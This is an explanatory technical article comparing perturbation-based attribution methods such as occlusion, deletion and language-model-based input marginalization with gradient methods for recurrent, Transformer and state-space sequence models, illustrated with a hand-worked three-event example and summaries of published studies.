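# Perturbation-based input attribution for recurrent and sequence models, compared with gradient methods

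## Attribution and the models it is applied to

Input attribution explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, that measures how much that part influenced the output. For a model that classifies film reviews, the parts are usually words, and the scores might show that "dull" pushed the model towards a negative rating and "charming" towards a positive one. For a model that predicts illness from a medical record, the parts might be visits or test results. People use the scores mostly to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence or gets its answers right because of accidental patterns in the data.

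*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution formally. A network takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and returns one number per class. The user picks a target class $c$, whose output is $S_c(x)$, and the attribution method returns $N$ scores, one for the contribution of each $x_i$ to $S_c(x)$. A score is positive if the input raised the output and negative if it suppressed it. For sequences, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) writes the input as $(x_1, \dots, x_T)$, where each $x_t$ is itself a vector. A word enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and most methods compute the word's score by summing the scores of those numbers.

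The user also has to choose which output to measure. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Each probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so removing a word can change the probability of "negative" without changing its logit. Two analysts can therefore give the same word different scores because one measured logits and the other measured probabilities.

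Input attribution measures how much each input in a given sequence mattered to a given model's output, but "how much" can mean different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which capital after ten years equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the multipliers and choose the second investment. But if she put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, she ends up with 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from the first and 10,000 from the second, so the ranking is reversed. Ancona and colleagues call attribution by multipliers local and attribution by contributions global. "Global" means that the actual input is compared with a baseline, here zero, and not that the attribution covers many inputs. Attribution scores are usually global in this sense.

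Attribution has an obvious meaning for a linear model but not for a nonlinear one, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) observe in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that researchers have no agreed definition of it. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further and argue that every method makes some assumption about what it means for an input to be absent, what to compare the output with, or how to divide credit inside the network. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which, by their account, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods may disagree this much because they measure different things, rather than because some of them have bugs.

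### Influence on the model and influence in the world

An attribution score is about the model, but it is easily misread as a claim about the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common example of ice cream sales and drownings. Both rise in hot weather, so a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings when given a higher sales figure. The sales figure influences the prediction, even though closing the ice cream stalls would not prevent any drownings.

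Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the distinction precise by giving each feature two variables, one for its true value in the world and one for the value entered into the program. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can set the entered value to anything, and any resulting change is in the program's output, not in the external world. On this view, the causal question about a model is easy because it requires only that a program's inputs cause its output. Sarpong and Commey seem more sceptical, writing that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. The two positions are easiest to reconcile by distinguishing two interventions. Changing an input value leaves the other inputs unchanged, whereas changing the thing it measures may also change other features.

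Cheng and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, changing an input shifts a model's prediction, averaged over a dataset, if and only if the input is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must represent the conditional probabilities in the data exactly, the dependencies in the data must match those of the causal graph, no relevant variable can be missing, and no input can be an effect of the outcome. If some causes are missing but have stand-ins among the inputs, the result still holds, except that some inputs that are not direct causes may also shift the prediction. These conditions are demanding, and someone training a sentiment classifier on film reviews, for example, cannot verify that the model represents the conditional probabilities exactly.

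Sometimes the analyst wants to learn about the world rather than the model, and then a different kind of score may serve better. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast two cases in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. In the first, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score, and reset the top features one after another to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the scores came from a method that varies inputs independently of one another than when they came from a method that accounts for correlations between inputs. In the second, a biologist wants to find the genes behind a drug response. They simulated a response from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the method that accounts for correlations recovered more of the true genes, because it gives credit to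 informative genes even if the fitted model does not use them. Crediting unused features can also mislead, as when the same method gave body mass index a nonzero score in a mortality model trained without it.

Removing an input and differentiating the output with respect to it are both ways to answer the loan applicant's question about what the program does with the numbers it receives.

### How an early input reaches the output

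A sequence model may receive an input long before it produces the output, and the path from input to output differs between architectures.

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. At step $t$ it combines the input $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a vector from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state $h_t$. The final output depends on the last hidden state, so in a network with a single recurrent layer, the first word of a fifty-word review can affect the rating only through the forty-nine later updates, any of which may weaken, transform or overwrite that word's contribution to the hidden state.

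The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates, which are units that multiply another signal by a value between 0 (blocking it) and 1 (letting it through). In the standard form, the network keeps a cell state $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$, where the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ is added. A third gate controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. An early word can affect later states in two ways. Its contribution to the cell state is carried forward, scaled by the product of all later forget gates. It also changes the hidden state from which the network computes those gates, and so can change how the network treats other words. For example, "not" may matter mainly because it changes how the network processes the "good" that follows it.

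The Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), has no recurrence. Its central operation is attention, in which each position takes a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, with weights computed by comparing the positions' contents. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so information flows only forwards. An early word can reach the current position in one operation, however far back it is, whereas in a recurrent layer the number of operations grows with the distance. Vaswani and colleagues count this path length both for the forward signals used to compute the output and for the backward signals used to compute derivatives. Because Transformers stack several layers, an early word can also act through the words in between. The weights at each position add up to one,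 so removing a word also changes the weight on every other word.

State-space models return to recurrence, but with an update that is linear in the state. In the basic version

$$h_t = \bar{A} h_{t-1} + \bar{B} x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t,$$

with the same matrices at every step. An input from $k$ steps ago then contributes $C \bar{A}^k \bar{B} x_{t-k}$ to the output, and the fading depends only on how long ago it arrived. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argue that this is a weakness for text, because a model with constant dynamics cannot keep the relevant tokens and drop the rest. Their Mamba architecture makes $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ depend on the current input. The step size works like a gate. As *PerfMamba* (2025) describes it, a large value down-weights the past state and a small one preserves it. Gu and Dao also draw the contrast with attention in terms of storage: a Transformer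 keeps the whole context available, while a recurrent model has to compress it into a state of fixed size.

In Mamba-type models, an early input's contribution to a later state can be written explicitly. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) does this for video classifiers by expressing the state that the classifier reads as a sum over positions. Each term is what that position added to the state, multiplied by the decay factor of every step since. The sum is exact only while the input-dependent coefficients keep the values they had for this particular video. Replacing one input changes its own coefficients. A short convolution before the recurrence spreads the change to neighbouring positions, and in the layers above it can alter the coefficients at every later step. Going from the state to a class logit requires a further approximation, because later layers transform the output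 of earlier ones.

### Removing and differentiating

Perturbation methods test whether an input mattered in the most direct way, by removing it and running the model again. The simplest, occlusion, replaces one input with a baseline such as a zero vector and records how far the output falls. The analyst only needs to be able to run the model, not see its internals, and the result is a measured difference between two outputs. The drawback is the extra computation, since scoring every word of a $T$-word sentence takes $T$ extra runs. The analyst must also choose the baseline and how many inputs to remove together. Ancona and colleagues found with images that the size of the removed patch strongly affects the resulting attributions.

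Gradient methods start from the derivative, which measures how fast the output would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for all inputs at once, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of inputs. For text, the derivative is taken with respect to the numbers in the embedding, because a word itself can't change by a tiny amount. A derivative alone is a multiplier, like the 10 in the investment example, so most gradient methods multiply it by the input's value, or average it over a range of inputs before multiplying. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which sends the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules of division, is closely related and sometimes equivalent to a gradient method. Ancona and colleagues proved that on a linear model, occlusion and the four backward-pass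 methods they studied all return the same scores. Differences between the two families therefore come from nonlinearity, and gates that multiply signals are one source of it.

### A three-event example

A model small enough to work out by hand makes the differences visible. It processes three events, and each event $t$ supplies two numbers: $r_t$, the fraction of the current state that it erases, and $w_t$, the amount that it writes. The state starts at $h_0 = 0$ and follows

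$$h_t = (1 - r_t)\,h_{t-1} + w_t.$$

| Event | What it does | $r_t$ | $w_t$ | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | erases half | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | writes 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The output is the final state, 2.

The rule resembles the LSTM's cell update, with $1 - r_t$ acting as the forget gate and $w_t$ as the gated new content. It is simpler because $r_t$ and $w_t$ depend only on the current event, so an earlier event cannot change what a later one erases or writes. The rule also resembles a special case of Mamba. *A Survey on Visual Mamba* (2024) shows that with a one-dimensional state and particular parameter settings, Mamba's update reduces to $h_t = (1 - g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$. In that case a single gate $g_t$ controls both erasing and writing, so a step cannot write without also erasing something. This rule uses separate terms for the two, so event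 2 can erase without writing.

The baseline for every event is $r = w = 0$, which leaves the state unchanged, as if the event had not happened. Real models rarely have a baseline equivalent to removing the input. For example, an LSTM that receives a zero vector instead of a word still runs a full update of its state.

Writing the final state out in terms of the events gives

$$h_3 = (1 - r_3)(1 - r_2)\,w_1 + (1 - r_3)\,w_2 + w_3 = 1 + 0 + 1.$$

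Half of the output comes from what event 1 wrote and half from what event 3 wrote. Event 2 contributes a term of zero, so a decomposition that holds the erasing fractions fixed, as Trędowicz and colleagues do with Mamba's coefficients, would give it no credit. Yet without event 2 the output would have been 3. Its only effect is to halve what event 1 left behind, so the size of that effect depends on event 1.

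A second version of the model clips the output at 1, returning the smaller of $h_3$ and 1. The states are the same as before, so $h_3$ is still 2 and the output is 1. Because 2 is well above the clip, a slight change to any of the three events does not change the output. The output is in saturation, a region where it responds little or not at all to its input and derivatives are zero or close to zero.

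The model here is invented rather than trained so that the true attribution is known. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even perfect accuracy on a dataset does not guarantee that a network has learned the process that produced the labels, so knowing the true attribution requires designing the network as well as the data. It also warns that judging methods only on designed networks may bias the evaluation. The three events can show how a method arrives at a score and where two methods differ, but not how often they differ in an LSTM or a Transformer trained on real text.

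## Removing one input or a group of inputs

If $f(x)$ is the output to explain, and $x_{[i \to b]}$ is the same sequence with input $i$ replaced by a baseline value $b$, then the occlusion score of input $i$ is

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[i \to b]}).$$

The analyst restores input $i$ before replacing the next one, so each score measures the effect of losing one input while all the others are present.

The method comes from image classification. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". A strong response inside a network does not guarantee a strong effect on its output.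 In a picture of a car, for example, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel.

### What to measure and what to remove

The formula does not specify which output to use. Arras and colleagues define occlusion for recurrent networks both as a difference in a class's raw score and as a difference in its probability, and the two can differ greatly in size. Suppose a model has two classes, and removing a word lowers the target class's logit by 2 while the other logit stays at 0. If the target logit falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If it falls from 10 to 8, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99966. For language models, the output is often the log-probability of a whole response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula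 as the log-probability of the response with the full context minus its log-probability with one piece of context removed.

The analyst also decides what counts as one input. In text, it can be a single number in a word's embedding or the entire embedding. Because the network is nonlinear, the scores of the separate numbers need not add up to the score of the word. Scoring each number in a 300-number embedding also takes 300 extra runs instead of one. In a medical record, the analyst can measure how much the model relied on one visit by removing that visit, or how much it relied on blood pressure by removing blood pressure from every visit.

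Neighbouring words often work together, so another option is to remove them in windows. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, score a word by removing every window of $N$ consecutive words that contains it, one window at a time, and averaging the changes in the raw class score:

$$R_t^{(N)} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{W \ni t} \left[ f(x) - f(x_{[W \to b]}) \right].$$

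They also distinguish occlusion from omission, which deletes the words and closes the gap, so that the model reads a shorter sequence.

### Early studies of erasure and omission

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units from language-processing networks. Their measure is the relative increase in the negative log-probability of the correct label, averaged over a set of examples $E$:

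$$I = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S_{\text{erased}}(e) - S(e)}{S(e)}, \qquad S(e) = -\log P(\text{correct label}).$$

Their printed formula subtracts in the other order, but damage is positive in their tables. Because the measure uses the correct label rather than the predicted one, a high score means the word helped the model get the answer right.

Li and colleagues trained three models to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Erasing "greatest" gave a score of 0.7 in the plain network, 5.6 in the LSTM and 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, and other strongly emotional words mostly followed the same order. The researchers suggest that gates help the LSTMs focus on words that express sentiment. Dividing by $S(e)$ may also contribute to the difference. If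 erasing a word halves the probability of the correct label, the score is about 34 when that probability starts at 0.98, but only 1.4 when it starts at 0.6. The LSTMs were more accurate than the plain network (50% and 53% against 45%), and if they were also more confident, the same proportional loss of probability would have given them higher scores.

Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. These scores can't go below −1, since erasing a word can at most remove all of $S(e)$. The lowest for the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label. The word praises one actress in a sentence that criticizes the film, and the model gave it too much weight. Li and colleagues found similar errors with irony and with emotional words that described a film's plot rather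 than its quality.

Their experiments on word vectors show that an input can have a high occlusion score because the trained network relies on it, even though the task can be solved without it. With GloVe vectors, a standard set of pretrained embeddings, erasing dimension 31 did by far the most damage on almost every task. When they removed that dimension and retrained the network, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, the network relied more evenly on most of the other dimensions, and its performance did not drop. The magnitudes of both dimensions correlate with word frequency, and other dimensions apparently carry enough of the same information.

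Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the effect of a missing word on the hidden state instead of on a class score. They deleted word $i$ from a sentence $S$ and compared the final hidden states:

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\left(h_{\text{end}}(S),\, h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\right).$$

This omission score needs no target class, so it works for any network that turns a sentence into a vector. But it doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered a particular output. The cosine also compares only the directions of the two vectors, so if deleting a word halved every number in the hidden state, the score would be 0.

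They applied it to networks built from gated recurrent units, a relative of the LSTM, and trained on image captions. One network predicted a vector representing the picture that a caption described, and two others predicted the caption's next word. In the picture network, omission scores were high mainly for nouns, lower for adjectives and lower still for verbs. For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the network retrieved a picture of a baby on a bed with a laptop. Without "baby", it retrieved one of a man lying on a bed. Scores were more even in the next-word networks, which were relatively more sensitive to grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions.

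Kádár and colleagues then tested how well a word's identity and position predicted its omission score. In the next-word network that shared its embeddings with the picture network, identity alone explained 36% of the variation, and identity and position together explained 70%. Words near the end of the caption had larger effects, as expected when a network predicts the next word from its final state. In the picture network, adding position raised the figure only from 49% to 51%, and words near the start tended to score higher, probably because the main objects usually come first in captions.

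The same noun could also score differently depending on its grammatical role. Words such as "dog" and "laptop" had high scores as the subject of a sentence but low scores as the second item in a pair joined by "and". Kádár and colleagues suggest that the second noun shares its contribution with the first, as in "A cow and its baby eating grass". If they are right, the network could still have used the word "baby" despite its low score.

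### Every removal in the three-event example

In the three-event model, event 1 writes 2, event 2 erases half of the state, and event 3 writes 1. The model is small enough that we can try every possible removal, with and without the clip at 1.

| Events removed | Output | Score | Clipped output | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
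| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the unclipped model, removing each event alone gives scores of 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1, but removing all three events lowers the output by 2. The totals differ because the single-removal scores count the erasure twice. Event 1 wrote 2 and event 2 halved it, so removing event 1 lowers the output by only 1. The score of event 1 already includes the loss caused by event 2, and the score of −1 for event 2 counts that loss again.

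Removing events 1 and 2 together gives a score of 1, although their separate scores add up to 0. Removing both takes away the 1 that remained of event 1's contribution after the erasure. The erasure has no further effect because, without event 1, there is nothing to erase.

The same thing happens when the analyst removes features instead of events. Setting $r$ to zero at every event gives a score of −1, and setting $w$ to zero at every event gives a score of 2. These scores also add up to 1, not 2.

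### How redundant inputs hide each other

In the clipped model, removing any one event leaves the output at 1, but removing events 1 and 3 together lowers it to 0. Either event is enough to bring the output up to the clip, because event 1 contributes 1 after the halving and event 3 contributes 1 directly. Occluding one event at a time therefore gives every event a score of 0, which would suggest that none of them mattered.

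Event 2 also scores 0, but for a different reason. Removing it never changes the clipped output, whichever other events are present. So a score of 0 can mean that an input is irrelevant, like event 2, or that another input can replace it, as with events 1 and 3. Single removals can't distinguish the two cases. Occlusion measures whether an input is necessary given the rest of the sequence, so two inputs that are each sufficient both score 0.

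Real documents often repeat facts, so this problem arises in practice. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested it on questions about long visual documents, using grey boxes to cover the lines that contained the answer. For 41–56% of the items tested, covering the region marked as evidence left the model's answer unchanged, while covering every copy of the fact changed it. In all of these cases, covering one region at a time would have made the evidence seem unnecessary.

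What a language model learned in training can also substitute for a removed input. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examined systems that retrieve passages before answering, and tested whether removing text could show if a claim came from the passages or from training. It used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Removing one passage at a time gave between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75. That still leaves many errors, and removing more text can't eliminate them all, because a model that learned the answer in training may repeat it with no passages at all.

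Repeating an input can lower its score, but *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that duplicating a piece of context can also inflate its total credit, because each copy can be removed separately and can have its own effect. The result depends on whether the output still responds to another copy, and the three-event model can produce both results. In the unclipped version, a second copy of event 3 would raise the output to 3 and each copy would score 1, while in the clipped version both copies would score 0.

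### Choosing which inputs to remove together

Removing groups can reveal redundant inputs, but the scores depend on how the analyst forms the groups. In the unclipped model, event 2 scores −1 when removed alone. With Poerner and colleagues' windows of two, it scores 0.5, the average of 1 for the window of events 1 and 2 and 0 for the window of events 2 and 3. Event 2 only lowers the output, but its score is now positive because one of its windows includes event 1. Windows can also miss redundancy between distant inputs. In the clipped model, no window of two covers both event 1 and event 3, so every event still scores 0.

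Ancona and colleagues measured how well individual scores predict the effect of removing a group. They drew 100 random groups of $n$ features from each input, summed the scores within each group, and correlated these sums with the change in output after removing the group. For occlusion, the correlation is perfect at $n = 1$ by construction, and it generally fell as the groups grew. It stayed near its maximum at almost every group size for a very shallow network for film reviews, because that network was close to linear. They also proved that no set of individual scores from the methods they studied can match the effect of removing every group unless the model behaves linearly.

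An analyst who doesn't know which inputs belong together can search for the group. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. A search for the smallest set that changes the clipped model's output would find events 1 and 3 and correctly leave out event 2. It wouldn't show how to divide the credit between events 1 and 3, which requires comparing many different removals. An exhaustive search is also impossible for texts of ordinary length, because a sequence of $T$ words has $2^T$ subsets, which is more than a million for 20 words.

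Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose which words to remove. It received a reward of $1/|D|$ only if removing the set $D$ changed the label, and a penalty encouraged it to keep or remove neighbouring words together. They tested it on classifiers that rated the rooms, service, location and value described in hotel reviews. The search had to remove more words to change a bidirectional LSTM's rating than to change that of a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences. For the LSTM, it also sometimes removed passages about other aspects of the hotel. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory network was easier to interpret. But the LSTM was also less accurate, at 30% against 39% on room ratings, and may have based its ratings on the wrong passages. The search is also approximate, so some of the extra words it removed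 may not have been needed to change the rating.

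## What replaces a removed input

A model can't process a sequence with a gap, so analysts who remove an input either replace it or shorten the sequence. How they do this can change the occlusion score. They mostly choose from six options.

| Replacement | Question the score answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | How does the output change if this input becomes zero? | Zero may be a meaningful value, or one that never occurs |
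| Training mean | How does this input's effect differ from that of an average input? | An average of many values may resemble none of them |
| Deletion, with the gap closed | What is the output for the shorter sequence? | Other inputs change position, and text may become ungrammatical |
| Mask token | What is the output with a marker for an unknown word here? | The model may never have met the marker in training |
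| Draw from the data | How does this input compare with values from other examples? | The drawn value may not fit the rest of the sequence |
| Draw from a model of the input given the rest | What does this input add to what the other inputs imply? | A predictable input scores near zero even if the model relies on it |

In the three-event model, event 3's score depends heavily on what replaces it. Event 3 writes 1 onto a state of 1, so it scores 1 against the baseline that does nothing. The average of the three events erases a sixth of the state and writes 1. Replacing event 3 with this average gives an output of 5/6 + 1, or 1.83, and lowers the score to 0.17, because event 3 writes as much as the average event. Replacing event 3 with each of the three events in turn gives outputs of 3, 0.5 and 2, whose mean is also 1.83.

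Averaging the inputs and averaging the outputs give the same score here only because the final state is linear in the last event. If the model clips its output at 1, replacing the last event with the average event leaves the output at 1, for a score of 0. Using the three replacements separately gives outputs of 1, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.83, for a score of 0.17. The scores differ because one replacement erases half of the state, and this effect is lost when the events are averaged first.

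### Fixed values and deletion

A fixed value removes information only if the model treats it as empty. Zero works well for a number that the model adds or subtracts, since it leaves the total unchanged. But a body temperature of zero in a medical record is an alarming measurement, and zero in a photograph is black. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a standard image classifier that labelled partly erased photographs as "crossword" or "jigsaw puzzle", regardless of which regions were missing. The classifier seems to have relied on the pattern of the erasure rather than the rest of the picture. The textbook notes that the mean or any other fixed value can have the same problem.

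Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, measured how much the fill value matters. They trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, ranked the pixels of each image by gradient, and replaced all but the top two of the 784 pixels. Accuracy was 99.5% when they filled the rest with the dataset's mean and 78.7% when they used the image's minimum. Filling with the maximum broadly reversed the results, so that replacing the lowest-ranked pixels now lowered accuracy. They suggest that the networks relied on edges between light and dark, which only some fill values preserve.

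Deleting an input avoids inserting an artificial value, but it changes the positions of the other inputs. In a series of hourly readings, for example, deleting one moves every earlier reading an hour closer to the output. Deleting a word can also make a sentence ungrammatical. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but as negative once the last word is missing. Many deletions would then produce large scores in a positive review and none in a negative one, whether or not the deleted words express any sentiment.

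### Averaging over likely replacements

Instead of one artificial value, the analyst can try many realistic ones and average the outputs. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sequence without input $i$, the score becomes

$$R_i = f(x) - \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, \tilde{x}_i),$$

where $p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability that the value $\tilde{x}_i$ would appear in that position given the rest. A draw from the data uses the overall frequency $p(\tilde{x}_i)$ instead, and so ignores the context.

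Harbecke and Alt's method, occlusion with a language model (OLM), estimates the sum by sampling. For each word, they drew 100 replacements from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. One of their examples is the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a classifier correctly rated as negative. The probability of a negative rating stayed at about 1 when "forced" was replaced with "cold" or "old", but fell below 0.001 when it was replaced with "warm" or "wonderful". OLM therefore gave "forced" a high score, while deletion, replacement with an unknown-word token and three gradient methods did not.

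Harbecke and Alt compared OLM's scores with those of other methods, sentence by sentence, on three classification tasks. The average correlation with deletion was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. OLM and deletion probably diverge most on grammar because deleting a word can create the kind of error the classifier is trained to detect. Correlations with gradient × input were close to zero on all three tasks, and those with integrated gradients ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. Harbecke and Alt argue that gradients are unsuitable for text because a slightly altered embedding corresponds to no word, but the low correlations do not show that OLM is more accurate.

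Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use the same average but compare log-odds instead of probabilities:

$$R_i = \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} - \log_2 \frac{m_i}{1 - m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the averaged probability. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and the full sum requires one run of the classifier for each. Kim and colleagues keep only tokens with a probability above $10^{-5}$, which left 791 per position on average and gave scores that correlated at 0.9999 with the full calculation. A twenty-word sentence still takes about 16,000 runs, compared with 20 for ordinary occlusion.

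Kim and colleagues begin their case against fixed replacements with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of a positive rating from 0.979 to 0.890, although a comma expresses no sentiment. Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053 from input marginalization and 0.175 from zero replacement. This difference supports input marginalization only if the classifier ignores neutral words, and the tags can't establish that. Kim and colleagues also found that the predicted probability fell faster when they replaced words in the order of their own method's scores, but the test used BERT to generate the replacements, as their method does. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this result and found that the ranking reversed when the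 test deleted words instead of replacing them.

The scores also depend on the model that supplies the replacements. Kim and colleagues explained the same classifier twice, first with the standard BERT and then with a BERT they had trained further on film reviews. The further training made "film" and "movie" more predictable, and the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

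### Why predictable words score near zero

The formula explains why this happens. Let $p$ be the probability that the language model gives to the word actually present, and let $\bar{f}$ be the average output over all the other candidates. The score is then

$$R_i = f(x) - \left[\,p\,f(x) + (1 - p)\,\bar{f}\,\right] = (1 - p)\left(f(x) - \bar{f}\right).$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the score approaches 0, however the classifier uses the word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score can't exceed 0.0003 on a scale from −1 to 1. This exact limit doesn't apply to the log-odds version, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, but Pham and colleagues found near-zero scores there too. They randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, and the scores of "hot" and "air" stayed near zero each time.

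Such words are common. Across three datasets, BERT's first guess for a missing word was correct 49%, 60% and 65% of the time, and the average probability it assigned to its correct guesses was between 0.81 and 0.86. At those probabilities, the formula leaves only 14–19% of the difference between the actual word and its alternatives.

Ordinary occlusion can also hide redundant inputs when the model can use either one. Input marginalization can hide an input even when the classifier has no substitute for it. A classifier could read "hot" and ignore "air balloons" entirely, and "hot" would still score near zero because a separate model can guess it from "air balloons". The score is therefore a reasonable measure of what the word adds to the sentence, but it poorly measures whether the classifier relies on that word.

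Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization is better than deleting words. They removed each method's top-scoring words from the training data, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when they removed 10% of the words using deletion scores, and to 76.2% using marginalization scores. At 20% and 30%, the two methods did not differ significantly.

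One reason may be that deleting a single word lowered these classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points with LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time. Using BERT to fill those gaps gave LIME a small but consistent advantage in the retraining tests, though it didn't bring the scores closer to human judgements. Realistic replacements therefore seem most useful when the analyst removes many words together.

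### Inputs unlike the training data

An off-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with half its words blanked out. A model still gives an output for it, often with high confidence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by repeatedly deleting the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model found the correct answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" in a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, with a confidence of 0.78. After the deletions had reduced the question to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

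This was typical, as the questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words and the inputs for a task that compares two sentences shrank to 1.5. People shown the shortened questions scored an average of 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for people shown the originals. Feng and colleagues explain that the models had never learned to give low-confidence predictions for meaningless text, because their training contained none.

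A low occlusion score therefore doesn't show that a word is unnecessary for the task. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" received the lowest score, although the paragraph described two teams and nobody could answer the question without knowing which one it meant. Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the scoring method. They are right about this first deletion, since the model made little use of the word. The later steps are harder to interpret, because each one measures a word's importance within a fragment that no user would type.

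In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to unrealistic inputs because a model's response to them depends largely on its design and its random starting weights, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They reject the common argument that the analyst can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. For a single trained model, they argue, there is no such ambiguity, since the change to the input caused the change in the output.

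Suppose a classifier rates the sentiment of single words. To explain its rating of "awful", an analyst replaces the word with a mask token and subtracts the new output from the original one. The difference is the word's attribution score. Every word's score therefore depends on the output for the mask token, which did not appear in the classifier's sentiment training data. Two classifiers could give the same output for every word in the dictionary but different outputs for the mask token, and the same word would then get different attribution scores.

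Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing random words, measuring how far accuracy fell. They trained ten copies of each classifier from different random seeds and removed the same words under every method. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and with an attention mask, which stops the other positions in a Transformer from reading the removed word. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than mask tokens did. Kim and colleagues had left the mask token out of their comparison because it does not appear in a classifier's own training. BERT's original training did include the mask token, which may be why classifiers built from BERT handle it well, but an LSTM trained from scratch has had no such training.

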